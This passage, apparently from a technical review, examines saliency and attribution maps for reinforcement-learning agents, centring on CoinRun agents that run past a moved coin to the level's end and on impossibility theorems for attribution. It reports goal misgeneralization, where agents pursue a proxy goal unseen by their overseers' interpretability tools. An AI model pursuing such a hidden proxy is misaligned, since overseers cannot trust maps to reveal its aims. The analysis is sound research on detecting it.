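| Chosen action, random-colour cover | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, the methods beat the random map, some by a lot. With a cover of random colours, several did worse than random, and in two of the other games the random map beat them all on the chosen action. Making the maps with grey patches instead of black raised the score of 0.54 to 2.98 but eliminated the advantage on the black cover. Scores also vary widely from frame to frame (the score of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2). Huber and colleagues conclude that no method suits every situation, and that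 a map mostly measures sensitivity to the kind of change used to produce it.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defend guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. The method had done badly in the tests on image classifiers, and Adebayo and colleagues had likened it to an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues found that its maps changed with how well an agent had trained, though they judged this by eye. Their best evidence comes from debugging one of their agents. It was scoring over 3,000 points, so nothing seemed wrong, but the gradients on the value side of its network were strong and chaotic. They found a wrongly connected layer there and a mistake in the merging of two branches. They used the map to decide where to look and then confirmed the problem in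 the code, a division of labour that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Beylier and colleagues presented their averaged maps in 2025 partly to answer this criticism. As a control for recolouring the bricks in Breakout, they also recoloured the score display and the wall above, which did not measurably change any agent's play.

The researchers then built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards. For each version, they tested 20 agents, giving each agent 100 trials in which it could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher average saliency, and swapping the colours made no difference. Other saliency methods produced the same main patterns.

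This test supports saliency maps much better than a few chosen frames do. But it still compares groups of agents with known rewards, and the reward could have shaped both an agent's map and its choice of ball. A harder test would be to take one agent whose training is unknown and predict from its maps alone which ball it will chase.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe misleading saliency maps of PPO agents in ordinary Pong. The agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. This works because the game moves that paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the two heights nearly always agree. The maps mark the ball and both paddles, which makes the agents seem to follow everything that matters. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier exposed this reliance on the opponent's paddle by hiding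 the opponent or changing its behaviour, after which the agents played worse.

Blüml and colleagues wrote a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This change should not make the game harder for a person, so a drop in the agent's score suggests that it relied on a shortcut. They made more than 200 such variations by overwriting the game's memory. On the 17 games in their main comparison, every kind of agent scored lower on the variations overall. As with the Amidar score, the Pong maps correctly showed which objects affected the output but not what role those objects played.

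*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) argues that the field still can't tell whether a saliency map is correct, because nobody knows the real mechanism inside a trained agent. Greydanus and colleagues had verified their maps only where they had planted the cue themselves. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program whose every step is known. For 64 games, its memory and screen output exactly match those of an established emulator.

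The work so far includes only a qualitative study of gradients, on the path from the joystick to the screen. The console's logic has no true gradients, so the program uses those of a smoothed version, and this substitution could cause a poor result. The known mechanism is also the console's, so a method that explains it correctly might still fail on a neural network.

### Which charges reach the CoinRun maps

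Hilton and colleagues made the maps in *Understanding RL Vision* with integrated gradients, which evaluates the network on scaled-down copies of layer 2b's activations. The game probably never produces those scaled-down activations, so a version of the complaint about unnatural pictures still applies, even though the method doesn't blur or paint over anything.

The randomization test also raises a question about these maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applied the test to integrated gradients, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the method's results "not so convincing". They looked much like the maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input, which still showed the outline of a bird after the network's weights had been randomized. Multiplying by the input puts some of the input into the map, whatever the network does with it.

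Hilton and colleagues multiply by the activations of layer 2b. If someone randomized only the layers above it, the coin detector would still be active at the coin and inactive over most of the screen, so the map could well have a blob on the coin, with an arbitrary size and sign. The position of a blob is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the network uses the coin. Its size and sign are more informative, but these were sometimes strange. Hilton and colleagues don't report a randomization test, and they list the trustworthiness of attribution among their open questions.

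For buzzsaws, the weight edits make up for much of this. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim is that buzzsaws are salient, so the agent has learned a buzzsaw feature, which makes it avoid them. Deleting the feature could have contradicted this claim, but it made the agent run into buzzsaws. The claim is therefore falsifiable, and the test links the feature to behaviour without assuming how a saliency map should look. The edit for enemies moving left does the same, though somewhat less clearly.

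The other explanations, including the one about the coin, have not been tested this way. The claim that the agent pressed down to delay a jump resembles the claim that the Seaquest agent misunderstood a diver. Attribution and dataset examples give some support to the claim that the agent detects coins, but not to the claim that it goes to them.

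## The agent that ignores the coin: what attribution showed

In 2021, Langosco and colleagues tested whether CoinRun agents go to the coin by moving it elsewhere. They published the full results in 2022. Their agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, and so did an older agent whose attribution maps had marked the coin as positive. The researchers then tried several ways of finding the cause inside the network, but those findings are much less certain than the agents' behavior.

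### The moved-coin test

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million steps, using 100,000 levels at the hard setting. The network was based on the full IMPALA design without memory, so it had the residual connections that *Understanding RL Vision* had removed. To test the agents, the researchers moved the coin from its usual place beside the end wall to a random place the character could reach.

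On the altered levels, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally passed the coin and continued to the end, where they jumped at the wall. The researchers saw this in several separate training runs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also found that an agent trained in the usual way typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

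When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and raising that share helped more. Shah and colleagues spread coin positions evenly over the rightmost fifth of every training level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. A little variety may be enough because an agent that misses the coin gets no reward and stays at the wall until the level times out, so these levels probably take up more of its experience than their number suggests.

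The same remedy worked less well in Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes touch the coin because it is in the way. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. If their agents had ignored the coin completely, they would have missed it about as often. They missed it less often, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training.

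The paper also says that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", which is hard to reconcile with that result. The coin seems to have affected what the agents did, though it may not have attracted them. The paper counts a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and still reaches the end. Suppose an agent that couldn't see the coin would do this in 40 runs out of 100, and the real agent does it in 30. In the ten runs that make up the difference, the real agent may have collected the coin, or an unfamiliar sight may have made it die or get stuck. The researchers measured deaths and stuck runs only on the training levels, so their figures can't separate these possibilities.

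Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reported how often agents collected the moved coin. They trained a standard agent for the same number of steps and tested it on 50,000 levels. Their baseline program chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. They also trained some agents further on moved-coin levels, using rewards that their proprietary algorithm had inferred without being told where the reward was.

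| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Retrained to pursue both the coin and the right-hand end | 65.42% |
| Retrained to pursue the coin | 71.70% |

Random rightward movement collects the coin on more than half of the levels, and an agent retrained to pursue the coin still misses it on more than a quarter. The standard agent scores about a fifth of the way up the narrow range between these two results. Its lead of 3.63 points over the random baseline, measured on 50,000 levels, is far too large to be due to chance in which levels were sampled.

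Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the standard agent beat the baseline only because it had learned to avoid enemies, lava and getting stuck. They watched it play, and in one example it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't looking for the coin, but weaker evidence against a slight pull towards coins, which might affect an occasional jump without making the agent turn back.

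Their baseline isn't enough to answer that question, because an agent that plays randomly also dies more often. An agent with normal skills and an invisible coin is a fairer comparison, and Langosco and colleagues found a difference when they used it. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the earlier paper, and report that one of its authors confirmed that the two papers used different baselines.

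*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a stricter meaning to the claim that an agent is trying to get the coin. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once something else guaranteed that outcome. By this test, the results of Shah and colleagues imply that the standard agent didn't intend to get the coin, because it would go on to the end of the level even with the coin guaranteed. An agent trained with coins in many places passes the test. The test depends only on behaviour and assumes that one can intervene in the game in enough ways. It also gives only a yes or no, so it can't show that a coin changes the agent's path slightly.

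### The published agent on altered levels

*Understanding RL Vision* labelled one of its agent's features "Coin", and the coin usually contributed positively to the agent's value estimate. In 2021, the researchers who had devised the moved-coin test ran this agent on their altered levels. Like their own agents, it went past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin.

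The earlier map was therefore a poor guide to what the agent would do, though it may have been an accurate map of the value. The researchers had to work out whether the critic still responded to the coin in a new place while the policy ignored it, or whether both outputs had stopped responding.

They tried to answer this in 2021 and again in the 2022 paper. As the table shows, the two analyses used different agents and mostly concerned the value function.

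| Analysis | Agent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and features on moved-coin levels, 2021 | Probably the published 2020 agent | Value |
| Value over the course of one run, 2021 | Not clearly identified | Value |
| Average value with and without a coin, 2022 | Trained for the moved-coin test | Value |
| Gradient maps, 2022 | Trained for the moved-coin test | Value |
| Permeable wall, 2022 | Trained for the moved-coin test | Actions, compared with value |

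Researchers first applied the attribution tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to the moved-coin levels in 2021. The coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's value estimate. This would make sense if the critic had responded to the coin and the end wall together, since one unit in layer 2b can cover both.

Next, the researchers computed a new set of features from play on the moved-coin levels. Several features, rather than one, now had many coins in their dataset examples. But the coins often appeared with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none of the features seemed to detect coins regardless of the surroundings. The researchers called the results somewhat inconclusive. They thought the network was somehow sensitive to the coin, but they couldn't tell exactly how.

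Part of the mixture may come from the levels. Once the coin can be anywhere, it will sometimes be next to a saw, so a patch chosen because it contains a saw may also contain a coin. To fix this, one would have to compare patches that contain both objects with patches that contain only one, rather than just look at more patches.

Finally, the researchers plotted the critic's value during a run on a moved-coin level. They thought it plausible, but not certain, that the value responded to the coin. It rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. This is the clearest of the three results, and it required only the critic's output at each step, not attribution. But it comes from one run, and a reader asked at the time whether the researchers had tried several.

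### Hilton's comments

Jacob Hilton, who led the 2020 study, replied to the 2021 analysis. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he gave several reasons not to conclude from the maps that the coin feature had disappeared.

The two halves of the analysis used different versions of the game. The published agent had learned on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares. Both the picture and the coin's position were therefore unfamiliar to the agent. This could matter for the coin feature in particular, since it also responded to one of the squares.

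This makes the change in the published agent's maps harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why agents trained on the Procgen version also ran past the coin. Hilton pointed out that the weights and interfaces for both versions were available, so the researchers could check how much the version mattered.

Hilton also noted that the researchers had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. If the coin's contributions shrank to a third of their old size, they would count for only about a ninth as much in the squared error that NMF usually minimizes, and NMF might well use its few features for something else. The coin could then still affect the value without having its own feature. Hilton suggested keeping the coin direction found on ordinary levels and measuring its attribution on the altered ones.

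Even if that attribution turned out to be low, the cause could be either of its two factors, the unit's activation or its average gradient. Suppose a coin unit has an activation of 3 and an average gradient of 0.02 on an ordinary level, which gives an attribution of 0.06. On a moved-coin level, its attribution is only 0.01. This could happen in either of these ways:

| Situation | Activation | Average gradient | Attribution |
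|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Moved coin, weaker activation | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Moved coin, weaker use | 3 | 0.0033 | 0.01 |

If the activation has fallen, the lower layers no longer detect the coin properly away from the wall. If the gradient has fallen, they detect it as well as before, but the layers above give it little weight in the forecast. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. An attribution map looks the same either way, so telling them apart would require recording the activations separately.

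He also noted that dataset examples show only a feature's strongest responses. So although coins were spread across several features in 2021, those features were not necessarily all mainly about coins.

Together, these comments considerably weaken the 2021 attribution results. They weaken the value trace less, since it doesn't depend on the choice of features. But if the trace came from the published agent, the missing speed squares could have affected it too.

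### Average values and gradient maps

In their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues replaced the single run with a larger sample of 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. They compared the average value that their own agent's critic gave to each group. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

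This is better evidence than the 2021 maps because the researchers trained and tested this agent on the same version of the game and didn't have to choose features or interpret colours. The comparison also includes the end of the level, where the coin normally sits. If the critic had relied on the coin as its main sign that the level was ending, its value estimate there should have fallen when the coin was missing.

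A small effect could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose the images divide equally among three stages, each with and without a coin, so that each group has about 158. If the coin is worth 1 and the values within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% margin for the difference between two groups is about

$$1.96 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{158}} \approx 0.022.$$

The false coin had raised the 2020 agent's value by 0.03. An effect of that size would be barely detectable here, and a smaller one probably wouldn't be. Averages can also hide opposing effects, for example if a coin beside a wall raises the value and a coin beside a saw lowers it. Removing the coin from each image and recording how much the value changed would have revealed effects like these.

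To find out what raised the value near the end, the researchers made gradient maps. They took the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel, averaged it over the colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred the result. This is the plain gradient method applied to the image, unlike the hidden-layer attribution of 2021.

The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, on both training levels and moved-coin levels. They also occasionally highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The gradient's sign was hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value, so the researchers looked only at its magnitude. They concluded that the maps alone could show only that the wall seemed more important than the coin. The coin might still matter somewhat for the value.

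Their caution is justified, and the way they drew the maps gives further reason for it. They divided each map by its own maximum, so colours can't be compared between frames. If the strongest gradient is 1.0 in a frame with the end wall and 0.1 in a frame from the middle of a level, a coin with a gradient of 0.1 will look faint in the first and as strong as possible in the second. They also blurred the gradients over a window of 5 by 5 pixels, with the corners given about 85% of the weight of the centre. This is almost a plain average, so positive and negative gradients on neighbouring pixels can cancel out. A tall wall covers several such windows, while a coin may fill only one or two.

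Because a gradient measures the effect of only tiny changes in colour, the wall could have a larger gradient than the coin even if removing the coin would change the value more. That is unlikely here, since the coin's presence barely affected the average across the 950 images. But the conclusion then depends on those averages, and the maps add little beyond suggesting that the wall was worth examining.

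### A wall that the agent can run through

On a normal level, the end wall is always at the right-hand edge, so an agent that heads for the wall looks the same as one that just keeps moving right. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it.

In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued to the right, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. In the run that the paper shows in detail, the agent moved away from the position where its critic's value was highest. It reached that position at around the 35th time step, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

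The researchers conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies, even though they shared most of their network. The critic assigned higher value to being at the wall, while the actor tended to move right. This is possible because the critic influences the actor only during training, when both proxies lead to the coin.

It is less clear whether the policy has "moving right" as a goal. During training, the level ended at the coin, so the agent never needed to stop beside a wall or turn back towards one. It may have learned to press right in nearly every situation, which would be a modest kind of goal, and had no other habit to fall back on once it was through. In either case, the agent wasn't heading for the wall, though someone with only the value maps would have picked the wall as its most likely aim.

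The experiment provides less evidence about the coin. A policy can have a strong tendency to move right and still be slightly affected by a coin along the way, as the invisible-coin baseline suggests.

### From the critic to "the agent"

Some summaries of this work make the evidence sound broader than it was. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest written mostly by Rohin Shah, reported in 2021 that both the policy and the value function "pay much more attention" to the right wall than to the coin. It credited this finding to the tools from *Understanding RL Vision*.

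The maps explained the agent's value estimates. The researchers' evidence about the policy came from watching the agent run past the coin, and that doesn't show which parts of the screen affected its actions. A map of the policy might have looked quite different. For instance, if the agent presses right whatever is on the screen, neither the wall nor the coin would have much influence on that choice.

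A reader of the 2021 analysis could easily make this mistake. After showing that the value rose at the wall, the researchers wrote that both the critic and the actor had learned to favour the proxy over the coin. This is fair if the evidence about the actor is its behaviour, but it could be read as a conclusion from the maps. Even the 2022 paper's caption for the gradient maps says that the wall appears more important "to the agent", although the maps explain only the critic's output. This wording is risky because, in the same paper, the critic gave the permeable wall its highest value while the policy ran through it every time.

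Retellings have also simplified the agent's behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that when the coin is moved, the agent ignores it and goes to the end of the level "regardless". This is a reasonable summary of what usually happens, but it leaves out that agents collected many coins on the way and missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it. A reader who took "ignores" literally would expect the coin to have no effect on the network.

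### Whether the network represents the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came close to that stronger claim in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They suggested that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, a conclusion they reached indirectly while trying to build an agent that asks for help when something unusual happens.

The researchers studied how an agent should decide when to ask for help. They trained one PPO agent on levels with the coin always at the end, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

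The researchers first tried five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its action. All of them helped it collect more coins, even when it rarely asked for help. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and hardly ever when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, where it seemed quite certain about running past.

They then used Deep-SVDD, which detects unusual data by learning to fit typical examples inside as small a sphere as possible and treating anything far from the centre as unusual. One version used the raw image, and another used the activations in the agent's penultimate layer, just before the action scores. The activation version did better, but the researchers found no connection between its requests for help and the coin's appearance in the middle of a level. It did about as well as asking for help at random moments.

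Neither result is strong evidence that the network doesn't represent the coin. The agent often saw coins in training, and only the combination of a coin and no end wall is new, so its activations on a moved-coin level might clearly represent the coin and still look ordinary. An uncertainty measure could also miss the coin if the agent recognises it but is still confident about running right.

The main evidence comes from another experiment, in which Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the moved-coin levels, only to see what was possible. At each step, a helper chose whether the original agent or the expert would act. One helper received the raw image, and the other only the original agent's penultimate-layer activations. The table shows how often each helper called on the expert.

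| What the helper received | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the raw image learned to call the expert when and only when the coin was there. The helper given the agent's activations seemed to call it near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. The researchers confirmed that many coins in its training data were on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a helper that couldn't tell where the coin was. They infer that the activations didn't contain the coin's location.

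That reading is plausible, but the contrast between the two helpers shows only that the second didn't learn to use the coin. Both helpers did far better than any other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The second helper's strategy based on ledges was so successful that it may have gained little from picking out a faint signal for the coin. The figures also don't fit the explanation perfectly. If coins are often on ledges and the helper asks near ledges, one might expect it to ask more often when a coin is present, but it asked less than half as often.

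A more direct check would be to train a simple classifier to detect whether a coin is on the screen from the penultimate layer's activations. Filan did something similar for the distance to the coin, using networks that predicted reward. Trinh and colleagues report no such classifier.

The strongest version of their claim also conflicts with the invisible-coin baseline. In a network without memory, the penultimate activations $h(x)$ are all that the action scores depend on:

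$$\pi(\cdot \mid x) = g(h(x)).$$

If an agent's penultimate activations are the same with and without the coin, its action probabilities must be the same too. The agent will then play as if the coin were invisible, and should miss it as often as the baseline. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed it less often, so the coin must have changed their penultimate activations at least slightly, unless the way the researchers calculated the baseline produced the difference.

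Trinh and colleagues studied a different agent, so both findings could be true. Both would also fit a less strict version of their claim, in which the coin may leave a weak trace that depends on its surroundings. The trace could be enough to alter an occasional jump but too little to be useful to the second helper. This would be consistent with the mixed features from 2021, in which coins appeared together with saws or coloured ground.

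The coin feature in the 2020 agent is a separate matter because it was in layer 2b, well before the end of the network. An agent could detect a coin there and then combine that information with the wall and other signs that the level is nearly over, which might leave little that was specific to the coin by the last layers. The 2020 agent also had a smaller network than the agent Langosco and colleagues used and trained about ten times as long, so it may have developed a clearer coin detector. None of these studies followed the coin through the layers of a single agent on moved-coin levels.

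## Why a map made on training levels can miss a proxy goal

On ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin and the end wall come into view at nearly the same time, so a network can predict reward about equally well from either. To predict what the agent will do when the coin is moved away from the wall, we need to know how the network treats a coin without a wall beside it. Attribution on ordinary frames can sometimes show this, but often it can't.

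### Sharing the credit between coin and wall

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) uses a toy example to explain why some of its agent's features had contributions of the wrong sign. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level becomes visible. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for a long wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Either way, the effect on training levels would be similar.

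Let $c$ be 1 when the coin is visible and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ do the same for the wall. Both networks then have the form

$$F(c,w) = ac + bw, \qquad a + b = 0.02.$$

The gradient with respect to $c$ is $a$ everywhere, so integrated gradients attributes exactly $a$ to the coin and $b$ to the wall. The two networks get different maps, and both are correct. The maps also correctly predict what a coin is worth by itself, which is 1% in one network and 3% in the other.

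Attribution can therefore still work when the coin and the wall are correlated. The correlation means training can split the network's reliance between them almost arbitrarily, but in a linear network the map shows the resulting split.

The arbitrary split does matter when applying one agent's map to another agent. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that if retraining can reverse the order of two correlated features, no fixed ranking of them can be faithful to every retrained model. This follows almost immediately from the assumption. Their survey is more informative, as they found rankings that changed with retraining on 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and mostly concerns models of tabular data, so it gives little idea of how often CoinRun agents would differ.

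### Different critics with the same map

The problem arises when the coin's effect on the value depends on the wall. In an invented example, the value is scaled to be 0 when neither object is visible and 1 when both are. An AND critic raises the value only when it detects both objects, so $F = cw$. An OR critic raises it when it detects either, so $F = c + w - cw$.

Integrated gradients moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ along the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. For the AND critic, the gradient with respect to the coin is $w$, and for the OR critic it is $1-w$. The coin's attributions are therefore

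$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The wall gets one half as well in both cases, by symmetry. The table adds a linear critic with the same map.

| Critic | Coin's attribution | Fall in value if the coin is painted out | Value of a coin without the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: $cw$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear: $(c+w)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
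| OR: $c+w-cw$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The two critics have identical maps but give completely different values for a moved coin. Painting out the coin does distinguish them, but the result can mislead. The coin appears most important in the AND critic, where it is worth nothing by itself, and irrelevant in the OR critic, where it is worth as much alone as with the wall. To measure the coin's value on its own, one has to remove the wall.

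Averaging the gradients also removes information that could tell the three critics apart. Along the path, the gradient for the coin rises from 0 to 1 in the AND critic, falls from 1 to 0 in the OR critic, and stays at one half in the linear one. (The ten-point approximation from the 2020 study would give averages of 0.55 for AND and 0.45 for OR, but only because ten points are too few.) Telling critics apart this way would be much harder in a real network, because the path scales tens of thousands of activations together and any of them could cause a change in the gradient.

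Ordinary play might also provide a few frames that show the coin without the wall or the wall without the coin. Those frames would help, but when the wall is just off the screen, there may still be other signs of the level's end around the coin.

The illustration shows only that a clear positive patch on the coin is compatible with almost any response to a moved coin. It does not show that a real CoinRun critic computes AND or OR. In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the coin made no significant difference to the average value even at the end of the level, which fits $F = w$ better than any critic in the table. An accurate map of that critic would give the coin zero attribution.

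"Almost any" can be made exact. Take the linear critic and add $k$ copies of

$$g(c,w) = cw - \tfrac{1}{2}(c+w).$$

This function is 0 when both objects are visible and when neither is, and integrated gradients gives each input zero. The map therefore stays the same for every $k$, while the value of a coin without the wall becomes $(1-k)/2$, which can be any number. A positive patch could even come from a critic that gives a coin without the wall a negative value.

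### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is general. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, and linear if the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their attributions. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

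The class of possible models must also be moderately rich. Roughly, it must contain models that behave differently near the input but offset that difference elsewhere, so that their attributions agree. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

A function of one input shows why completeness causes the problem. Suppose $f$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. It could rise steadily from 0 to 1, or climb to 1.5 and then fall back to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, even though slightly increasing the input would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second. Linearity extends this result to functions of many inputs, because one can add a bump that is 0 at both the baseline and the actual input without changing the attributions.

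Now suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether a model has a certain property, such as relying on a spurious feature. The sensitivity of this test is how reliably it detects the property in models that have it, and its specificity is how reliably it clears models that don't. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in the worst case

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignored the map and randomly answered "yes" 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the map can guarantee better results than guessing.

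In CoinRun, we would want to learn from the map whether a visible coin still raises the value when the wall is gone. The AND and OR critics are a small case of the theorem, because any rule that uses only the map must give the same answer for both.

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient can correctly describe what happens very close to an input, but moving the coin is not a small change. The theorem's bound is also for the worst case, and training may seldom produce networks like the ones in the proof. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* partly addresses this with an average-case result and with experiments on image models, where inferences from attributions were close to chance. It has no experiments on CoinRun, so how badly attribution does there has to be tested.

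Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to it. In the two-object illustration, one evaluation with the coin and no wall is enough. In CoinRun, one could redraw a few hundred frames without the end wall and record the value with and without the coin.

### Two later responses

Two papers from 2025 develop the argument in different directions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with a person who knows the model's output $f(x_0)$ but has not yet seen an explanation. For that person, the model could be any function $g$ in some class with $g(x_0) = f(x_0)$. The explanation rules out the functions that would have produced a different explanation. They call it informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set,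 where complexity means roughly how well functions from the set can fit random labels.

Gradient explanations are provably uninformative about differentiable functions in general. They become informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

In the illustration, a map with one half on each object rules out critics that depend only on the wall or only on the coin. But it leaves $k$ free, and the answer about the moved coin depends entirely on $k$. Maps for thousands of training frames don't solve this, because the neighbourhood that matters contains isolated coins, which never appear in those frames.

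The results of Günther and colleagues don't transfer directly to these maps. The researchers study tabular data and leave the implications for images to later work. They analyse the gradient at a single point, whereas integrated gradients also uses gradients along the path. They note that SHAP recovers the coefficients of a linear function and of a generalized additive model (a sum of separate functions of each input), which agrees with the linear case above.

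Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, measure how far a function can depart from that case. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that give zero to inputs with no effect. For a smooth function, such a method gives the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also changes only gradually as the function changes, the size of the remainder is at most

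$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, L\, d\, M,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ is the largest curvature of the function, and $L$ depends on the method and the input. A linear critic has $M = 0$ and no remainder. The AND and OR critics have $M = 1$. At $(1,1)$, gradient times input gives each object 1 in the AND critic and 0 in the OR critic, so the remainders that bring both to one half are as large as the attributions themselves.

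Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by giving up completeness and keeping linearity. In the simplest version of their method, the attribution of one input is the output averaged over all values of the others. For the coin in the illustration, this means

$$\int_0^1 F(1,w)\, dw,$$

which is 1/2 for the AND critic, 3/4 for the linear one and 1 for the OR critic. The three are now distinguishable because the average includes situations with a coin and little or no wall. But a trained network may behave unpredictably in those situations, and somebody has to construct them. At that point it is probably simpler to move the coin.

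### What the value leaves out about actions

A perfect account of the value function would still not explain the policy. Training pushes the critic to use anything that predicts reward, including a coin that makes no difference to what the agent should do. It pushes the actor to distinguish two kinds of frame only if different actions work better in them. On training levels, running right is the best plan before the coin appears and usually afterwards too. A critic that responds strongly to the coin can therefore share a network with an actor that hardly responds to it. The agent that ran through the permeable wall had this kind of mismatch, because it moved away from the position its critic valued most.

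A map of the policy would avoid that problem but could miss a tendency to move right altogether. By completeness, the attributions for the "right" action add up to

$$z_{\text{right}}(A) - z_{\text{right}}(0),$$

the difference between that action's score on the frame and its score when every activation in the layer is zero. Suppose the later layers contain fixed terms that give "right" a score of 4.0 and every other action a score of 0 before anything on the screen has any effect. If the score on some frame is 4.3, the map divides up the remaining 0.3. It might show a saw and a platform, both with small effects, and the preference that determines nearly all of the agent's behaviour would appear nowhere.

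A perturbation map could fail in a similar way, since blurring each patch in turn would hardly change a preference that doesn't depend on any of them. Alternatively, the preference might depend on something nearly always visible, such as the floor. The map would then highlight the floor, but few people would guess from this that the agent tends to run right.

One could easily look for fixed terms by setting layer 2b to zero in the published network and reading the action probabilities. Counting how often "right" is the most probable action across many different frames would also reveal more than a map.

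### Attribution through time

Every map so far explains an output at a single moment. A goal can usually be seen over many moments, for instance when an agent goes around an obstacle and then returns to its course. Jumping right on one frame could be part of reaching the coin, avoiding a saw or running to the end of the level.

The unfinished draft *Saliency as causality* tries to extend attribution across time. It argues that ordinary gradients miss part of the cause of an agent's behaviour because the cause runs through the game. If an agent presses a light switch, its action affects its later visual activations, but no connection inside the network links the two. For the frame at step $t$ and an action score $z$ one step later, the missing route is

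$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial a_t} \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

The middle term is the gradient of the next image with respect to the agent's action. The CoinRun program doesn't provide this gradient, but the project's simulator, a recurrent network trained to imitate the game, does. The agent's weights stay fixed while the simulator trains.

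In one example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the twentieth step, and just before the jump, the map shows the saw contributing to it. The project also tested its interpretation by swapping two directions in the agent's memory, so that activity that would have represented a saw represented a box instead. The agent then jumped onto saws much more often. The test is sensible, but the draft has only placeholders for the statistics.

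The simulation was also simpler than the real game. The project turned off the background images, and the simulated agent always took its most probable action. The simulation also sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin. Studying a proxy goal this way is harder still, because recordings of ordinary play never include what happens after an agent passes a coin in the middle of a level, and a simulator trained on them would have to extrapolate.

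### Goals and changed circumstances

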